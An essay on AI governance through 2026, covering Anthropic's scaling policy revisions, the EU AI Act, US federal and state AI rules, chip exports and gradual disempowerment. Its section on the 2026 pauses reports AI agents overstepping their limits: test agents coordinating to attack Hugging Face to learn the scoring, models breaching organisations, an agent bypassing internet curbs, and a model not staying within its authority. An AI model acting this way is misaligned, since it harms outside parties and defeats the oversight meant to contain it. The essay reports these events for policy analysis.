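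Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build more capable models outran its safeguards. It planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in method, rose fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while effective compute was still a sixfold rise short of the real danger. Even if a model reached that warning point just after one test, the next test would come with a rise of about 1.5 times still to go. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

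Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. It did allow for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP".

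Anthropic relaxed some details over the next two years. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet measure it with confidence, and began running its regular tests every six months instead of every three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), updated to version 2.2 in May 2025, still contained the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards the same month and later judged their cost reasonable.

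Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now commits to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
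- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if even one competitor near the frontier has weak safeguards. Anthropic may still choose to pause, and it writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. It now publishes goals for its own safety work and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as binding. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review some of these reports.

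Like OpenAI with AGI, Anthropic has had trouble defining its trigger. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the rate of progress while other causes halved it, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

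### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

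Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to act once models became dangerous, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards required at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

These reasons stemmed from a worry that if a careful company paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

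Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and had sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2019. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he thought securing models against state attackers within the next two years would require a pause, perhaps of several years, and that Anthropic should not pause for that long alone. He also worried about the company's honesty with itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced a pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models were below it, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

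A critic could reply that this pressure is a reason to let outsiders judge the models. Removing the penalty for a bad result makes that result easier to report, but also makes it matter less.

Karnofsky answers several other objections. One is that Anthropic has told its rivals they can weaken their own promises. He thinks companies would have abandoned such promises anyway once they became burdensome, and that an open revision does less harm than a sudden retreat. Another is that regulators might conclude the industry's promises were empty. He accepts that they might, but hopes they will conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation.

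Another objection is that Anthropic has signalled it will be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each gains more by cheating. Karnofsky denies that the industry is in one, because some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rival's unilateral restraint, so Karnofsky still needs to show that these companies would refuse a joint pause.

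### Did competition defeat the pledge?

As written, Anthropic's pledge to pause did not depend on what competitors did, since the company had expressly ruled out their actions as an excuse. The pledge more plausibly relied on the hope that governments would coordinate safeguards. Without that coordination, Anthropic had no clear way to meet the higher safety levels while continuing to build more capable models.

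Karnofsky had been pushing for a revision for about a year, mainly because of what he saw as design flaws. The political climate did become less favourable after 2023, but he doesn't regard this as new or as the main cause of the change. When he promoted the idea in 2023, he already thought that companies could not secure their models against states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the approach partly because he expected companies to object to anything unachievable, and hoped to "figure something out" if necessary.

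Anthropic learned from experience that its tests would leave a lot of uncertainty, and it removed its own limits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly learned after signing that their cuts were too small, but they responded with stricter limits.

The pledge would probably have lasted longer if governments had started to require similar safeguards from everyone. Karnofsky acknowledges that the situation might be different if there were broad support for regulating AI like nuclear power. But he also writes that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, so he might have wanted to revise the policy anyway.

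This evidence suggests that Anthropic mostly changed its mind, before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. But both accounts come from the people who made the decision, and they naturally present it as a matter of principle. A long pause would also have been very expensive for a company that raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026.

Karnofsky says people had wrongly come to see the old policy as binding. This is hard to blame on careless reading, because Anthropic itself had called the original policy a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes it in the same words.

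### The pauses of 2026

Both companies had voluntarily paused some of their work by the end of August, although Transformer, a publication about AI, had run an article on the change in February with the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude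 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The table lists the main pauses that followed. Reinforcement learning, which appears in three rows, is training by trial and error.

| Company | Date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
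| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

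OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News reports give different causes for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

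These events suggest that a company can pause alone despite competition. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI then stopped valuable work and gave up a planned release while its competitors were free to continue. Anthropic paused some training although its policy no longer committed it to doing so.

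His prediction may still be right, because most of these pauses were short or narrow. A company with a lead of several months can pause for two weeks and still be ahead. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one it shelved, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. A pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought the old RSP might have required, would be a much harder test. The September pause had no fixed end and covered more work, so its eventual length will be better evidence.

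Most of the pauses also followed real break-ins, whereas the original RSP was supposed to make Anthropic stop before a dangerous model did any harm. OpenAI came closer to that idea on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). But OpenAI had traced the July attack to its own agents less than three weeks earlier, so it's hard to tell how much its rules contributed to the decision.

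The attribution test is meant to explain why a policy failed, but here the companies became more cautious. The incidents were still intermediate developments, of the kind Barnett deliberately left off his list, such as accidents that make restraint easier. A policy that seems politically or commercially impossible in February may be possible by August, which is a reason to prepare for it in advance.

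### Two calls to pace development

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it progresses, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to do the same. A separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for developers to pace their work.

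Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. At the end of the month, Meta and Anthropic were among six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits.

Amodei's first proposal could make version 3.0 of the RSP more demanding. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has contained the risk. At present, Anthropic would have to rely largely on what those competitors chose to publish. Evaluators inside each company could supply better evidence, but if one leading developer refused to admit them, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the promise did not apply.

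## What happened to AI laws made since 2021?

Governments have also changed their AI policies within a few years. The European Union rewrote its draft AI Act because general-purpose models had arrived, and postponed part of the Act after passing it. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Later that year, while negotiating with China over trade, he agreed to let American companies sell it better AI chips. Of these changes, only the AI Act rewrite was mainly a response to new technology.

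### How general-purpose models got into the EU AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The maker of an ordinary chatbot mostly had to tell people they were talking to a machine.

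This approach suited programs built for one job. But a single language model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help someone break into a computer network. Under the draft, a company that turned such a model into hiring software would have been responsible for risks that only the model's developer could test for.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while EU legislators were still working on the draft AI Act. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 gave specific duties to developers of the kind of model behind ChatGPT. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct. In December the negotiators agreed on a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, and the Act became law in June 2024.

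Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it works and give information to companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, as OPI, the Greek copyright office, explains. The Act presumes that models above its compute threshold pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to this group, and can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve. Parliament and the member states may object to a change, but it doesn't require a new law. This resembles the adjustment procedure in the Montreal Protocol.

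The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act assumed that an AI system's risk comes from its intended use. That assumption was already doubtful when the Commission published the draft, because OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, could attempt many kinds of task. ChatGPT made the problem obvious, and legislators fixed it before the Act became law, so new technology made the draft outdated but did not defeat an enacted law.

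The EU's slow procedure may have helped the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* criticizes the Act for taking more than three years to pass while AI advanced faster and faster. But if the EU had finished in early 2022, its new law would have had no rules for the models that mattered most by the end of that year.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

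The Centre for Future Generations also expected the Act to be difficult to amend, but the EU amended it less than two years after it entered into force. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied.

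| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

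The official reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have technical standards for how to comply. The Commission first proposed making the delay depend on when the standards and testing bodies were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are late again, the duties will either apply without them or need another postponement.

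Advances in AI had not made the high-risk duties obsolete by 2026. Hiring software, for example, could still discriminate and needed to be checked for it. But the duties depended on standards that arrived late, so the delay passes the first two questions of the attribution test. The third is harder to answer because the AI amendments belonged to a larger package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules and help its companies compete. Late standards don't explain the rest of that package, so the Commission might have sought some relief for AI companies even if the standards had been on time.

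The same amendments also made the law stricter by banning AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Legislators can evidently amend the Act quickly when they agree that a harm is serious, though it also helped that this harm was visible and few people defended it.

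### Enforcement in Europe

The rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests, and formal investigations could follow. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from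 the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

The July attack on Hugging Face also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act generally exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act would not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out of the test and affected the EU market. Some lawyers dispute this reading, so the companies might challenge it in court.

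This is a better example of an intermediate development than ChatGPT. When legislators finished the Act in 2024, they could reasonably expect an unreleased model to stay inside the company testing it. Two years later, agents could break out of testing and attack outsiders. Whether this defeats part of the Act depends on how the courts rule and, if the Commission loses, on whether legislators amend the exemption.

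A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned budget and staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to build up the capacity to verify what developers report about their own compute and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

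### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, when Congress had passed no general law on AI. The order gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. Its most important demand on companies was that those developing the largest models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. For this, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents obtain information from industry for national defence.

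Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require quarterly reports, but never finalized it. It had also proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained large models, but that rule never took effect either.

Other work survived. Agencies had already completed many of their tasks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on generative AI remained available. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced two days after the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept working with companies that volunteered their models for testing. The White House replaced Biden's rules on agencies' own use of AI but kept the requirement that each agency have a chief AI officer.

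A change of government explains this repeal almost completely. The Republican Party had promised it in its July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. Reasoning models had begun to weaken the order's compute threshold by late 2024, but the party had made its promise earlier and for a different reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on the day of the repeal, too late to have influenced it. If Kamala Harris had won the election, the order would very likely have remained.

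The order therefore passes the attribution test on all three questions. It depended on the next president's support, the election removed that support, and the order would probably have survived otherwise. But people could have foreseen this risk without forecasting AI progress, because any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and it was clear in 2023 that a new president might take office within fifteen months.

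### State laws and the attempts to override them

California passed its law on frontier models eight months after the repeal of Biden's order, and New York and Illinois followed. These laws go further than the order in some ways, such as requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but the order also required companies to report training runs they were still planning. The repeal was not the only cause of these laws, since California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in August 2024, which the governor vetoed.

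Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to establish federal preemption, under which national rules would override these state laws:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His order also denied some broadband funds to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".
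- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state laws for three years, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported. They introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's conflict with federal rules.

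By late November 2026, none of these efforts had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But pressure can weaken a state law without overriding it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, which the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one based on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the state might have softened it even without the lawsuits.

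Governors from both parties have also jointly defended their states' authority over AI. On 22 November, the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The governors accepted that the federal government should handle national and international risks.

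### The November 2026 elections

The elections of 3 November made a strong preemption law less likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, more than half of the voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice.

AI companies and investors had spent heavily on both sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives figures for the two main groups:

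| Group | Aim and backers | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation; Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation; Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still open |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the victory led to protests by OpenAI employees, after which Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation. Both groups then largely stopped backing candidates directly in the general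 election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). One exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million backing a Republican senator, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

The new Congress includes Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote the main AI laws of California and Colorado. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

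Democrats still can't pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The same vote requirements that help protect state laws from a broad federal override also make a strict national law difficult to pass before 2029. A change of government can therefore restore support for AI rules only slowly and partially.

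### The White House accord

The Trump administration moved towards more oversight in 2026, though not through legislation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI risks (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

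The accord came twenty months after Trump ended mandatory reporting, and about two months after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. It looks like a response to events, since the president and his party had not changed. The accord goes further than Biden's order by calling for outside auditors. But the order carried a legal duty, while a company that ignores the accord risks only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

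### Chip exports to China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly to keep them from helping the Chinese armed forces. Chinese buyers could still try to get chips through other countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the most advanced chips worldwide. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Eighteen close allies would have had easy access to the chips, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and China would have remained cut off.

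Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Trump was visiting Gulf states that week, some of which wanted to buy large numbers of chips. The policy changed because a new government saw American interests differently, not because the technology had changed since January.

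The decision caused confusion about older restrictions that remained in force. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. After the Diffusion Rule lapsed, subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's best chips without a licence, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied, more than a year after it dropped the Diffusion Rule.

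The United States and China also began bargaining over export controls. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. In October, China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each country suspended its measure for a year (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

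In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the American government. A month later the Commerce Department, which had usually refused such exports, began reviewing them case by case, including exports of similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Exporters had to show, among other things, that enough chips remained for American buyers and that an American laboratory had tested the shipment, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

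By May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to records released by a House committee (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Tencent alone had permission for 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100 in the MIRI draft treaty. If Tencent put all 150,000 chips into one cluster, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a week at full speed, or perhaps three weeks in practice.

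Almost none of these chips reached China. American officials told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there by February (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)) and that exports were still "minimal" in July (Shepardson and Freifeld). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. By then China was itself limiting imports and requiring the companies to keep most of their permitted chips outside the mainland (James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)). Nvidia has since said it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

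American policy therefore loosened much more on paper than in practice, in large part because Beijing wanted to build up its own chip makers. This may not help the United States for long. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* sets out the main disagreement. Some people argue that controls push China to make its own chips and that sales would keep it dependent on American companies. Others reply that China already wants self-sufficiency and that sales would only fill the gaps in its supply until it can supply itself.

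The administration that decided to license the H200 had tightened chip controls earlier in 2025, so the decision shows a change of interest more clearly than a change of government. The controls depended on Washington continuing to treat them as a security measure and not as something to bargain with, and within a few years it stopped doing so. China's progress in chip making gave supporters of sales an argument, but officials could also have used it to argue for stricter controls.

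American policy tightened again in November 2026. A scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, drew attention to allegations that Megaspeed had helped China obtain restricted chips. The Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. Leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, so that a future president could not trade the ban away without Congress. Roll Call (2026) reported that a House committee had already voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill restricting chip exports, despite the White House's opposition.

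### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have kept discussing AI's dangers despite their dispute over chips. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

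A treaty like MIRI's would need far more than this, because neither government has offered to limit its own AI development. But a channel for incidents could be useful even between governments that distrust each other, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was after 1963. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its campaign for global AI rules because it thinks the elections have weakened Trump, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening in working with Congress but expects it to take time.

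## Could AI's early effects weaken the institutions needed later?

In most of the cases so far, a change in politics or technology defeated a particular rule. AI could also do more general damage by weakening the governments, elections and public debate that any later rule would depend on. Some writers expect this to happen through a series of crises, and others through a slow loss of influence that few people notice. Researchers have begun to measure AI's effects on jobs and opinions, but they know much less about its effects on governments.

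### Leicht's argument

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that governments will probably have to make decisions about superintelligence at a bad moment. His argument has five steps:

1. Human-level AI will be in wide use for some time before anyone builds superintelligence.
2. Government policy will strongly affect how superintelligence turns out.
3. Governments will make the important decisions during this interval, because before it they will know too little and voters will care too little.
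4. By then, human-level AI will have disrupted labour markets, relations between countries and governments' grasp of the technology.
5. Governments in such turmoil are likely to decide badly.

Leicht expects the interval to last years because businesses need time to adopt AI, researchers may need new breakthroughs, and companies have to build much more computing capacity. He accepts that his argument would not apply if AI systems improved their successors so quickly that superintelligence followed within weeks. Governments would then face superintelligence with their existing institutions and rules, before unemployment could destabilise them and before they had time to learn anything.

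He thinks policy can make a difference because AI projects need so much computing power and electricity that a capable government can find them and set conditions. Better training methods could weaken that advantage, as they do compute thresholds. Some governments have started earlier than his argument suggests they could. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence in September 2026, before AI had displaced workers on a large scale.

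Leicht expects three kinds of disruption. AI agents that can do any remote job could displace a large share of office workers, including wealthy and politically influential ones in every region. The anger could lead to crackdowns on AI or to social programmes that governments can't afford. Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind, and some might attack a rival before it grew stronger. Leicht compares this with Japan's war against Russia in 1904 and Germany's decision to go to war in 1914. Lastly, slow-moving legislatures could lose track of a technology that many of their members already struggle to understand.

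Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that conflict erodes the trust and cooperation countries need to prevent other catastrophes. They also explain that governments fall behind technology companies because the companies know more about their own products, pay higher salaries and lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them.

In Leicht's argument, the same public attention that makes strong policies possible also makes bad ones more likely. He recognises this tension, and expects governments to become open to drastic measures of both kinds. He also doubts that one alarming event would focus their attention, because so many would be happening at once. He advises preparing now by planning for job losses, widening access to AI and improving officials' technical knowledge.

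### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without any crisis. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence governments and economies both deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and because institutions need them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to run its offices, and it needs most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Even rulers who care little about the public therefore have reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had invested in education.

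If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that let AI decide, so competition would push people out of one role after another. AI companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to use the state to protect their jobs. Young people and employers might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would hasten the replacement.

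AI could make people dependent on government payments. Wages and other pay for work make up about 60 percent of the American economy. If that share fell to, say, 20 percent, households would need other income worth 40 percent of the economy to replace the lost pay. Some households would own shares in AI companies, but the rest would rely on payments from a government that needed them less than before.

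Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, and may even be richer than today, but have little say over where the economy and culture are heading. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

Weakened institutions could prevent an outcome such as superintelligence under human control, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. A treaty on superintelligence could also stay in force while the governments enforcing it stopped representing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent this.

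The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the disempowerment account treats society as a passive victim, with many feedback loops that make the problem worse and almost none that hold it back. But new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand protection from AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier protesters. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and are already adopting AI in different ways.

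These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would probably become less effective as AI replaced more workers. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His objection is strongest in the early years, when workers still have the bargaining power to win lasting legal protections.

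It's also uncertain how far good government depends on the state needing people's work. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes wages. No society has ever been able to do without most of its people's labour, so there is no direct evidence for or against what Kulveit and colleagues predict.

### Is AI already reducing jobs?

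The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up, then followed employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

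They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

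AI is a plausible cause because young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help them work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their estimate depends heavily on which other explanations they account for. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25.

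| Allowing for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
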